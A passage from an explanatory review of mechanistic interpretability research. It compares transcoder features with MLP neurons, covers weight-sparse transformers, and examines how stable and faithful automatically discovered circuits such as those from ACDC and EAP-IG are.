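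Both results fit the argument, but neither shows that the CLT skipped a step. A CLT that correctly merged duplicates would also move activity into the early layers. The two kinds of transcoder for Gemma came from different groups, so they may differ in more than design.

### The MIT license

The most concrete example from a real model is Gemma 2 2B completing the MIT license, a standard software license it has memorized. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the per-layer graph, one group of features promotes forms of "sell", and another promotes present-tense verbs in lists. Together they make "sell" almost certain.

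The verb features also respond to text other than this license. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented license. Lange and colleagues could not find a matching group in the CLT graph. Its features for "sell" connected mainly to features in the first two layers, many of which respond to particular words. Someone reading the CLT graph would conclude that the model had only memorised the sentence, while the per-layer graph suggests that the model also uses general grammar.

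The steering experiment shows that the verb features can affect the output on varied text, which is evidence against pure memorisation. But nobody knows the true mechanism, and Lange and colleagues accept that the per-layer transcoders might show an intermediate step that the model doesn't have. The CLT may also have failed to learn this feature for some other reason, as one commenter on the post suggested.

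Another commenter asked for a test of the toy model on inputs other than 1 and −1, and cared about unfaithful circuits only if they led to wrong predictions on new inputs. Lange liked the proposed test but replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two models could multiply any numbers perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in schools, and a diagram of one would still be wrong about the other. This difference may not matter to someone who wants to predict a model's answers, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether the model actually carried out an intermediate calculation.

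Lange and colleagues think the most promising fix is to penalise each output direction separately, so that the penalty for writing to four layers is four times the penalty for writing to one, but they had not tried it. A commenter who tried it for the open model Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would at least prevent the longest jumps.

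### Why Arora and colleagues returned to neurons

The original model's neurons avoid this problem because they are part of the computation researchers want to explain. They also leave no reconstruction error. The usual objection is that neuron circuits are far too large, but Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons overstated their size by measuring the wrong numbers and using an inaccurate scoring method.

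An MLP block first expands its input into a long list of neuron activations, h. It then multiplies the list by a matrix, the down-projection, to produce the shorter vector that it adds to the residual stream:

m = W h

Earlier work often used the entries of m as the "neurons" to compare with learned features. But each entry of m mixes contributions from thousands of neurons. The architecture also doesn't give these entries separate meanings, since one could rotate m and adjust the later weights to compensate. In contrast, the block applies a non-linear function to each entry of h separately, which favors aligning useful patterns with individual entries during training. When Arora and colleagues used h instead of m, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

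They also changed how they estimated each neuron's importance, using relevance patching (RelP). *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method as a more accurate form of attribution patching. Attribution patching relies on the gradient, which can be misleading when the function is curved. RelP replaces the gradient with a coefficient calculated by treating some parts of the computation as constant.

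The activation function SiLU, which many recent models use, shows the difference between attribution patching and RelP. SiLU multiplies x by σ(x), a number between 0 and 1. At x = −1.28, the output is about −0.28, and the gradient is 0 because the curve is at its lowest point. Setting x to 0 raises the output by 0.28, but attribution patching predicts no change. RelP holds σ(x) at its value of 0.22 and correctly predicts a change of 0.22 × 1.28 = 0.28.

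RelP also holds attention patterns and normalisation constant, as attribution graphs do. When two signals are multiplied, RelP gives each half the credit. Without this halving, each factor in 3 × 4 = 12 would get a credit of 12, for a total of 24.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP's estimates with exact activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect object identification prompts. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 large, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the exact results, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. Both methods need one backward pass, while the integrated gradients method that Arora and colleagues compared with RelP needed ten.

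### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues applied both changes to the agreement benchmark of Marks and colleagues. They found each circuit in Llama 3.1 8B using 300 sentence pairs and tested it on 40 others.

About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four sentence structures. These circuits matched those made from SAE features, even though the SAE circuits could include error nodes. The method also worked without corrupted sentences for comparison, which matters because ordinary text rarely comes in matched pairs. The researchers ablated only neurons and left the attention heads running, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism.

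A list of 200 neurons may be short enough to inspect, but the connections between neurons are harder to simplify. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, removed the weakest connections and tested what remained. They needed about 100,000 connections to exceed a faithfulness of 80%, which is too many for anyone to read in a diagram.

### The capital of Texas in neurons

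To see whether neuron circuits are understandable as well as small, Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote 50 questions that require identifying a city's state and then that state's capital. For the Dallas question, the method selected 257 neurons. Another language model had written descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the same six groups as in the transcoder diagram.

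Some neurons fit their group's name only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron promotes words ending in "un". The researchers chose 23 of the 257 neurons based on their descriptions and already knew the transcoder diagram, so the matching groups are weak evidence on their own.

The steering results are stronger. Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's most likely answer for five of the six groups, all but "state", mostly as their labels would suggest. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group produced the capitals of other states. The researchers chose the strength separately for each group, so these tests, like the transcoder experiments, show what the neurons can do when their activations are altered.

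One neuron had a consistent effect on other questions too. Neuron 8079 in layer 23, from the "say a capital" group, is active on the word "is" before the name of a state capital. Scaling its activation alone by a factor between 0 and 2 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 examples. For instance, the model would answer "Texas" when asked about Dallas. This supports the view that the model identifies the state first, and that this neuron helps with the step from state to capital.

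### Readable parts and small circuits

Anthropic's earlier comparison, in *Circuit Tracing*, favoured learned features over neurons. Ameisen and colleagues set every neuron activation below a chosen threshold to zero and compared the remaining neurons with transcoder features. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) did better than per-layer transcoders on every measure, including automated ratings of how understandable each unit is, and both did much better than neurons. Superposition predicts this result because it gives many neurons several unrelated meanings.

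Arora and colleagues object that this was not the simplest comparison, which would keep the tracing method and replace the features with neurons. A threshold on activation also selects neurons that are highly active, whether or not they affect the answer. But the two studies were largely asking different questions:

| | *Circuit Tracing* | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Varied text | Sentences from one task |
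| Neurons kept | Those with high activations | Those with large estimated effects on the answer |
| What they measured | Whether each unit has a clear meaning, and how well the units reproduce the model | How few units can do the task |

Both results can be true. A neuron that responds to plural nouns, chemical formulas and French surnames has no clear label, but on an agreement task it may respond only to plural nouns. It would count as one useful node in Arora and colleagues' circuit but score badly in Anthropic's ratings. A small circuit of neurons for one task is therefore compatible with superposition.

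Shabalin and Piotrowski (October 2026) compared the two kinds of units more directly in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They kept only the most active neurons at each token and counted positive and negative activations of the same neuron as separate features. On Gemma 3 4B, they first replicated Anthropic's result that neurons were worse than transcoders at reproducing both the MLP outputs and the model's predictions. But after they trained one linear correction for the output, the neurons preserved the predictions better than transcoders did. The transcoders still reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately, so some of what they capture seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

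At their strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but across the full range of activations they were noticeably harder to interpret. Transcoders were also much better at representing narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers selected the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. The transcoder feature was active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in almost none.

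Learned features and neurons also overlap. In 13 open transcoders, many features had nearly the same input and output directions as a single neuron. In the later layers, these features typically accounted for around half of all feature activity. They were also the most reproducible. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with about 32,000 features each from different random starting points, roughly 9,800 features appeared in both, and 7,600 of those matched a neuron. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 appeared in both.

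A feature that changes with the random starting point is a poor candidate for a part of the model. Still, some features that match no single neuron seem useful. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three neurons that each have several meanings, and the transcoder combines neurons into a cleaner "red" feature. In two open CLTs, the features that relied most on writing to later layers tended to match neurons least. Shabalin and Piotrowski see this as tentative support for the concern that cross-layer connections are unfaithful. The evidence is indirect because a feature can combine several neurons and still describe the model correctly.

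### Training models with sparse weights

Transcoders and neuron circuits are both ways to simplify a model after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained small models at OpenAI to have simpler connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few places.

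The researchers trained the models on Python code and, for each of 20 simple tasks, searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average activation. At the same level of performance, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary dense model that predicted text equally well. Ablating the circuit's few nodes also severely damaged performance. Each arrow in these diagrams is an actual weight, so there are no error nodes or replacement model.

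One circuit determines whether the model closes a string with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron in the first MLP block detects any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

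Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested, so that the model can close it with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the circuit, because the researchers had not used these inputs to find it.

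At a fixed model size, making the weights sparser produces smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger improves this trade-off, but sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The researchers have not been able to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they do not expect the method to produce frontier models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

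To study existing models, Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. This approach has the original problem again, because the sparse model is a replacement that might work differently from the dense one.

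### Pruning can create a circuit

Even in a sparse model, the search for a small circuit can give the wrong answer. The LessWrong post *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) reports a replication of Gao and colleagues' work with models trained on simple stories. As in the original work, sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the search also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. This circuit reached over 95% accuracy with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she". The model had no reason to learn the nonsense task, so the search had presumably assembled the circuit from parts that serve other purposes.

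Some nodes also changed roles when the rest of the model was removed. One was active on female names in the pruned circuit but on male names in the full model.

Many of the 77 successful searches also found circuits that failed completely on sentences about two people of the same gender. The model had to complete each sentence with the pronoun for the first person, and the search used only sentences in which one person was male and the other female. A circuit can solve these by finding the first person's gender or by giving the opposite of the second person's gender. The second method gives the wrong answer when both people have the same gender. The full model still chose correctly 81% of the time in those cases, so it could not have been relying on that method.

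A commenter on the post suspected that neuron circuits might have the same problem, but had not checked. Removing many nodes together can cause errors that happen to cancel out and produce the right answer. Arora and colleagues select neurons by their estimated effects instead of searching for a set that gives the right output, which should make this less likely. The commenter suggested a stricter test of ablating random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the nodes outside the circuit and checking that the circuit still works each time.

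## Different diagrams for the same task

Searches for a circuit can find different subgraphs for the same behaviour. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), Chen, Jin and colleagues describe two subgraphs that both perform the indirect object identification (IOI) task with perfect accuracy but overlap by only 4.1%. Much work on circuits assumes that a behaviour has a single mechanism, or nearly so, and that a good search will find it.

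Diagrams for the same task can differ for several reasons. The search for edges may be unstable, so running it again selects different ones. Many small subgraphs may be able to do the task, and the search may pick one more or less arbitrarily. Or the model may use different mechanisms for different prompts. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the diagrams alone, so they need other tests.

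### How ACDC prunes a graph

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their procedure, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), needs a graph of the model's parts, a task and a threshold τ. It works as follows:

1. Start with the full graph and take one node.
2. Replace the activation that passes along one of its edges with the value from a corrupted prompt.
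3. If the output changes by less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Test the node's other edges in the same way, then go on to the next node.

Researchers often measure the change in output with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If C is the circuit so far, ACDC removes edge e when

KL(full model, C without e) − KL(full model, C) < τ

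A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that departs further from the model.

The procedure has trouble with redundant paths. Suppose a model can copy a word by route A or route B, either of which is enough, and the threshold τ is 0.001. On common words, removing A changes the output by 0.0011, so ACDC keeps it. Removing B then changes the output by 0.0009, so ACDC removes it. On rare words, removing A changes the output by only 0.0009, so ACDC removes A. It then keeps B, because removing the only remaining route would ruin the output. A difference of 0.0002 in the effect of removing A therefore produces two circuits with nothing in common, even though the model has both routes in both cases.

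### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Makou and colleagues tested how often this happens in practice. Their task, Literal Sequence Copying, doesn't depend on what the words mean. Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model has to continue with the target word.

In each of four conditions, the researchers drew all the words in a prompt from a different frequency band, based on how often the words occur in the Pythia models' training text. In a fifth condition, the control, they mixed the bands in proportion to their natural frequency. They matched the bands for word length and used only lowercase words. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, with three independent sets of prompts for each condition, which gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits.

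This table compares the circuits' edges with how well they work. Overlap is the Jaccard overlap, and accuracy is that of the circuit on its own:

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
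| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

The circuits did almost as well on other conditions as on their own, even though their edges differed in ways that could suggest special circuitry for rare words. Circuits from the same band had slightly more similar edges than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. The share of edges common to all five conditions fell from 65.5% in the smallest model to 15.4% in the largest. Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between edges and performance "phantom specialization".

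Most of the differences in structure between circuits came from the search. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits from the same band, but each circuit worked about as well on the other sets of prompts as on its own.

The researchers then examined the edges that distinguish one band's circuit from another's. They started with the universal core, the edges found in all five conditions, and added the edges specific to one band. If those edges did special work for that band, they should have helped it most. The measure is

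transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and 73.3 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. Transfer efficiency ranged from 81 to 97% across the models. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

These gains are surprisingly large for edges that occur in only one condition. They match the whole gap between the universal core and the full circuit, so the added sets may also have included edges shared by some of the other conditions. That would make high transfer less surprising. But the complete circuits also transferred well, so the conclusion does not depend on this test alone.

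The universal core, made up of the edges found in all five conditions, includes most of the familiar copying mechanism, in which previous token heads pass information to induction heads. By itself, it achieved 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. If ACDC selects a different redundant route each time, no route appears in every circuit, so the universal core omits them all. A core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model above 70M parameters.

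Pythia-1.4B was the one notable exception to the easy transfer. Its circuits from the two lower-frequency bands scored 92.1% on the higher-frequency bands, but circuits from the higher-frequency bands scored only 71.7% on the lower ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the low-frequency circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. The asymmetry did not appear in their second task, subject-verb agreement, where edges specific to a band had a transfer efficiency of 94 to 99% and the core shared by most conditions again recovered nearly all the accuracy.

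### Interchange tests and a control with two mechanisms

If the model represents rare and common words in the same way, their activations should be interchangeable. Makou and colleagues tested this by running prompts from two bands and replacing one prompt's residual stream at the last token with the other's. In models of 160M parameters or more, the output became the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. Success rates for swaps between bands and within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

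This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the swap worked best late in the network, where the residual stream probably already contains the answer. In Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, the best layer was the last one. The test shows that the bands share a format for the answer, but it gives little evidence about the steps that produce it. The model did settle on an answer later for rare words (78 to 90% of the way through the layers) than for common words (61 to 72%).

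To check whether their tests could have detected two real mechanisms, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, with a cue at the start of each prompt indicating which rule applied. Under one cue, the model had to copy a word that had followed the query earlier in the prompt, and under the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a table it had memorised during training.

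Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while removing MLP blocks did the reverse. The rules therefore depended on different parts, which the researchers established before they ran ACDC. They then compared the circuits as before:

| | Copying words of different frequencies | Copying and memorised answers |
|---|---|---|
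| Overlap within a condition | 0.39 to 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Overlap between conditions | 0.37 to 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Transfer efficiency | 81 to 97% | −6% |

In the control, an overlap of 0.14 would be expected from the circuits' sizes alone. The transfer efficiency is decisive because edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms when the separation is this clear, but they might miss a subtler division in a trained language model, where two mechanisms can share many heads and MLP blocks.

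### Whole components and single edges

The result also depends on what researchers leave intact when they test a circuit. Suppose a head sends its output to 50 later parts of the model, and ACDC selects only one of those edges. An edge-level test keeps that edge and corrupts the other 49, while a source-level test keeps all 50 because the head belongs to the circuit.

In Pythia-1.4B, switching from edge-level to source-level evaluation raised the universal core's accuracy by 85 percentage points, from about 12% to about 97%. In the smallest model, the increase was 22 points. The looser source-level test lets the model use paths missing from the diagram, so an incomplete circuit appears nearly complete. It also hides differences between circuits, because circuits with different edges often contain the same components.

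A high source-level score can still support a claim that the right heads are in the circuit, but not a claim about the arrows between them.

The study covered only one family of models, two tasks and one kind of variation. ACDC kept or removed each edge for all token positions at once, so the circuits could not show whether two bands use the same edge at different positions. The transfer tests could not reliably detect advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. The circuits consisted of whole heads and MLP blocks, and Makou and colleagues leave open whether circuits made of learned features have the same problem.

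### Circuits that fail on another version of the task

The first version of *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, from May 2026, reaches a different conclusion. Rai, Geva and Yao changed the wording, difficulty or subject matter of a task while keeping its basic rule. For each version, they used EAP-IG, which scores edges by integrated gradients, to find a circuit, and kept the highest-scoring 5% of edges.

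The average Jaccard overlap between circuits for different versions of the same task ranged from 0.30 to 0.66. Some circuits also transferred poorly to other versions. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for two-person IOI sentences had a faithfulness of 73% on those sentences but only 42% on sentences with three people. This is better evidence of a difference than the earlier result from a faster method, because that method's circuit for the two-person sentences barely worked.

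The largest failures were in entity binding, where the model is given a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and asked what is in one of the boxes. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a circuit found on questions about the second item had 111% faithfulness on those questions but 33% on questions about the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring positions also shared more edges than circuits for distant ones. This gradual change suggests that the model retrieves an item differently depending on its position. For addition in Llama 3.1 8B, however, changing the version of the task lowered faithfulness by at most 7 percentage points.

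A later revision of the paper allows for the ordinary variation between searches. Of 136 pairs of versions, 43 had circuits that transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. Clear evidence of separate mechanisms was therefore uncommon.

The two studies are compatible. Makou and colleagues changed the words in a fixed template, so the model could apply the same copying procedure throughout. Rai and colleagues changed the number of people, the sentence structure or the position of the relevant item, any of which may require extra steps. They also chose edges by a different method, so their overlap figures are not directly comparable with those for ACDC.

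### What a transfer test can show

To interpret the score from a transfer test, researchers need to know how well the circuit works on its original prompts and how well a circuit found on the new prompts does there. They also need repeated searches on the same kind of prompt, to see how much variation is normal. The possible results have different explanations:

| Result | Likely explanation | Possible complication |
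|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | The same computation can handle both sets | The circuits may be large enough to contain two mechanisms |
| Only one transfers | One circuit has parts that the other lacks | One set of prompts may simply be harder |
| Neither transfers | The two sets need different parts | One or both circuits may work poorly even on their own prompts |

A result in the first row means that the difference between the circuits does not harm performance on those prompts, but the model may still take different steps.

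Rai and colleagues showed that a circuit can contain two mechanisms. They mixed entity binding with addition and searched for a single circuit. With an equal mix, the circuit's faithfulness was 85.1% on entity binding and 89.8% on addition. A circuit found on entity binding alone scored only 5.8% on addition, but when addition made up just 10% of the mixture, the addition score rose to 87.1%. A reader could not tell from these high scores that the circuit combined parts needed for separate tasks.

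As a remedy, they propose grouping prompts before searching for circuits. They estimate which edges matter for each prompt, cluster prompts with similar estimates, and find a circuit for each cluster. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the clusters mostly separated the two versions. All the IOI prompts and 87 to 99% of the entity binding prompts fell into clusters dominated by one version, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

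The circuits for these clusters were less clear. In four of the seven pairs, different circuits clearly worked on different versions. For pairs whose circuits transferred in at least one direction, the clusters were not consistently more informative than random groups. Clustering can therefore suggest where mechanisms differ, but researchers still need a transfer test to confirm the difference.

### Unstable circuits and fragile scores

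Several explanations may agree perfectly with a network's outputs. Makou and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Méloux and colleagues examined networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce a network without error, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size.

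Several explanations can pass every test equally well, a problem called non-identifiability. This is different from random variation in a search, where more prompts can make an unstable estimate more precise. To choose between equally successful explanations, researchers would need a new kind of test or a stricter definition of a valid explanation.

In another 2025 paper, Méloux and colleagues treated circuit discovery as statistical estimation. They found that gradient-based edge scores varied greatly between inputs and that paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the EAP-IG circuits. A single circuit therefore needs some indication of its uncertainty.

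A finished circuit's faithfulness score also depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed in *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* (2024). Changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of two discovery methods.

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, provide a good illustration. They used their library, CircuitKIT, to find circuits for two tasks in six models. For each task and model they repeated the search with three random seeds, each of which selected a different sample of prompts. They also calculated two versions of faithfulness. The patching score gives everything outside the circuit its activation from a corrupted prompt, while the ablation score sets it to zero. Four of the twelve results show the pattern:

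| Model and task | Overlap between seeds | Patching score | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, IOI | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IOI | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| GPT-2 small, later year | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Phi-2, IOI | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Across all twelve, the overlap between seeds was 0.80 to 0.92 and the patching score was at least 0.91, but the ablation score ranged from 0.24 to 1.00. A search can find nearly the same circuit with every seed, and that circuit can still fail when the activations in the rest of the model are set to zero. The low scores may partly reflect the unnatural effect of zeroing so many activations, so they do not prove that the circuits are wrong.

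The agreement between seeds is also less impressive than it looks, because large circuits overlap much more by chance than small ones, and these kept about 70% of the model's components. Two random selections of that size would share 49% of all components and together cover 91%, so their expected overlap is 0.49 / 0.91 = 0.54. The observed values are well above that.

Seth and colleagues also compared six discovery methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The circuit found by one of them, contextual decomposition, had a patching score of 0.89 and an ablation score of 1.00. Yet none of the method's 15 highest-ranked components were heads in the published IOI circuit, and 12 were MLP blocks. The scored circuit was much larger than these 15 components, so it may still have included some of those heads.

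ACDC did poorly in this comparison, with scores of 0.21 and 0.04, because the researchers forced its set of edges into a circuit with a fixed number of components. In Makou and colleagues' tests, ACDC did far better than EAP-IG at the same number of edges. Neither comparison shows which method is better in general.

### Circuit stability as a sign of generalisation

Variation between circuits may still reveal something about the model. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, suggests that a model which has learned a general method should use similar circuits for different cases of a task. Sun avoids choosing a cut-off for edges. Each edge e instead gets a score:

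c(e) = average change in performance when edge e is ablated

To compare two kinds of prompt, Sun ranks all the edges by this score for each kind and calculates the Spearman correlation between the rankings.

Sun applied this to addition in Gemma 2 2B, with a separate set of scores for each of the 64 combinations of number lengths from one to eight digits. At a correlation threshold of 0.4, all 64 types of problem formed one connected group, which suggests that some parts matter for addition in general. At 0.6, they split into about five groups, and problems with a longer first number were mostly in a different group from problems with a longer second number.

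When Gemma added a six-digit number and a two-digit number, it was right 70% of the time if the six-digit number came first, but only 47% of the time if the two-digit number came first. A model with a general method for addition should handle both orders equally well, because the order of the numbers does not affect the sum.

Whether a difference in circuits is a bad sign depends on the rules of the task. Sun also tested the model phi-1.5 on logical expressions. Parentheses make no difference to an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value, but adding them changed which edges were important, and the model's accuracy fell by 40%. In expressions with both "not" and "and", parentheses can change the correct answer, so a good model should process these expressions differently depending on their parentheses.

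These results make low stability a plausible warning sign for poor generalisation, but the evidence is mostly correlational and covers only a few models and tasks. Low stability also doesn't always mean poor generalisation. In the copying study, Pythia-1.4B had the least similar circuits and still copied words from every band with at least 92.9% accuracy. Sun's continuous scores may avoid some of the arbitrary choices that ACDC made in that study, but they can still differ between two circuits that carry out the same algorithm. Sun accepts this and argues that a model with fewer duplicate mechanisms is preferable anyway.

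### Majority votes and certified circuits

The simplest remedy for an unstable search is to repeat it. Makou and colleagues recommend at least three searches on independent sets of prompts, keeping the edges found in most of them, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. In their study, combining the three searches raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points and hardly changed how well the circuits transferred. Repeating ACDC searches takes a lot of compute, since the 75 circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time.

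A majority vote can also discard important routes. If a model has three interchangeable routes and ACDC picks each a third of the time, none is likely to get a majority. The core shared by most conditions worked well in the Pythia models, but researchers have to test whether such a core is sufficient.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn the vote into a mathematical guarantee. Their method can use any search procedure:

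1. Make a smaller dataset by deleting each example with probability p.
2. Find a circuit with the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each edge appears.
4. Include an edge if its estimated probability of selection is reliably above a threshold t, and exclude it if its probability of being left out is reliably above t.
5. Abstain on all other edges, which means leaving them out of the final circuit.

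With 99.9% confidence, the decision to include or exclude an edge would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to r examples in the original dataset, where

r = log(1.5 − t) / log p, rounded down

For t = 0.95 and p = 0.6, this gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one changed example. Deleting 90% of the examples each time would raise r to 5, but the search would have much less data.

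Anani and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small with EAP-IG as the search procedure. This table gives each circuit's best accuracy and the share of edges it needed. "Shifted" prompts come from a different distribution from those used in the search:

| Task and test prompts | EAP-IG: edges | EAP-IG: accuracy | Certified: edges | Certified: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, ordinary | 30% | 100% | 12.9% | 100% |
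| IOI, shifted | 80% | 99% | 48.7% | 100% |
| Harder IOI, shifted | 30% | 85% | 29.7% | 91% |
| Later year, shifted | 4% | 100% | 0.8% | 100% |

The certified circuits were smaller and at least as accurate, which suggests that many of the unstable edges were unnecessary. The researchers tuned the method's settings for each task and reported the best ones, so the circuits may shrink less on a new task. Because they reused calculations, all 1,000 searches together took only about 2.4 times as long as a single one.

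The guarantee covers only a limited number of changes to the examples, so it does not apply when every sentence is rewritten in the passive. It also does not ensure that the edges are right, because the method will certify a mistake that EAP-IG makes on nearly every sample.

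## Whether shared parts mean a shared mechanism

A circuit that comes out the same in every search may still consist mostly of parts necessary for everything the model does. If two tasks' circuits overlap, as the IOI and Colored Objects circuits did in GPT-2 medium, the model may take the same steps in both tasks, or both tasks may simply depend on the same general-purpose parts. These two explanations are easiest to tell apart when we already know how the tasks are related.

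### Circuits for editing strings

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to edit strings of symbols in ten ways. Four of the operations join two strings or delete one of them. The other six work on a single string:

| Operation | Result for A B C D |
|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D |
| Echo | A B C D D |
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| Reverse | D C B A |
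| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |

To find a circuit for each operation, the researchers gave every activation in the attention layers and MLP blocks a number between 0 and 1. A value of 1 keeps the activation, and 0 replaces it with its average on that task. They trained these numbers to minimise

(difference from the full model's output) + λ × (sum of the numbers)

while gradually forcing each number to 0 or 1. As a check, they also applied the method to four operations in transformers whose circuits they already knew, and it recovered every neuron.

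The circuits kept between 13% of the activations, for copying, and 39%, for joining two strings in reverse order. The researchers then ran each circuit on the other operations. These are the accuracies for the six operations on single strings:

| Circuit | Copy | Echo | Repeat | Reverse | Swap | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 99% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 16% | 1% |
| Echo | 83% | 93% | 0% | 1% | 8% | 0% |
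| Repeat | 90% | 6% | 86% | 12% | 21% | 1% |
| Reverse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% | 1% | 0% |
| Swap | 65% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 94% | 7% |
| Shift | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 95% |

The circuits for echoing, repeating and swapping can usually copy a string, but the copy circuit can rarely perform those tasks. This makes sense if copying is one step in each of them. The copy circuit can't repeat a string, even though repeating amounts to copying twice, so it presumably lacks whatever starts the second copy.

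The overlap between these circuits is a poor predictor of whether one can do another's task. The repeat and copy circuits have a Jaccard overlap of 0.27, and the repeat circuit copies with 90% accuracy. The reverse and copy circuits overlap more, at 0.34, but the reverse circuit never copies correctly. Of the six circuits, reverse and swap overlap most, at 0.42, yet they do each other's tasks only 1% and 27% of the time. All these overlaps are well above the 0.1 or less expected from random sets of the same size, so the circuits do share parts, but the shared parts are not enough to carry out both operations.

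Scores that give partial credit can also mislead. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on the swap task, on a scale where 1 means that a circuit's output probabilities match the full model's. But copying and swapping give the same symbols except at the two ends of the string, and the copy circuit scored 0.01 at the positions where the right answers differ.

### Combining two circuits

Mondorf and colleagues also combined pairs of circuits by keeping every activation in either one. The repeat circuit echoed a string 6% of the time and the reverse circuit never did, but the combined circuit did so 78% of the time. Combining the swap and reverse circuits produced a circuit that performed the shift task 33% of the time, compared with 7% and 0% for the separate circuits.

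Combining the circuits weakened some of their original abilities. Adding the reverse circuit to the repeat circuit lowered accuracy on repeating from 86% to 69%, and the combination reversed strings correctly only 10% of the time. The researchers suggest that adding a circuit shifts the activations towards a form that suits a different operation.

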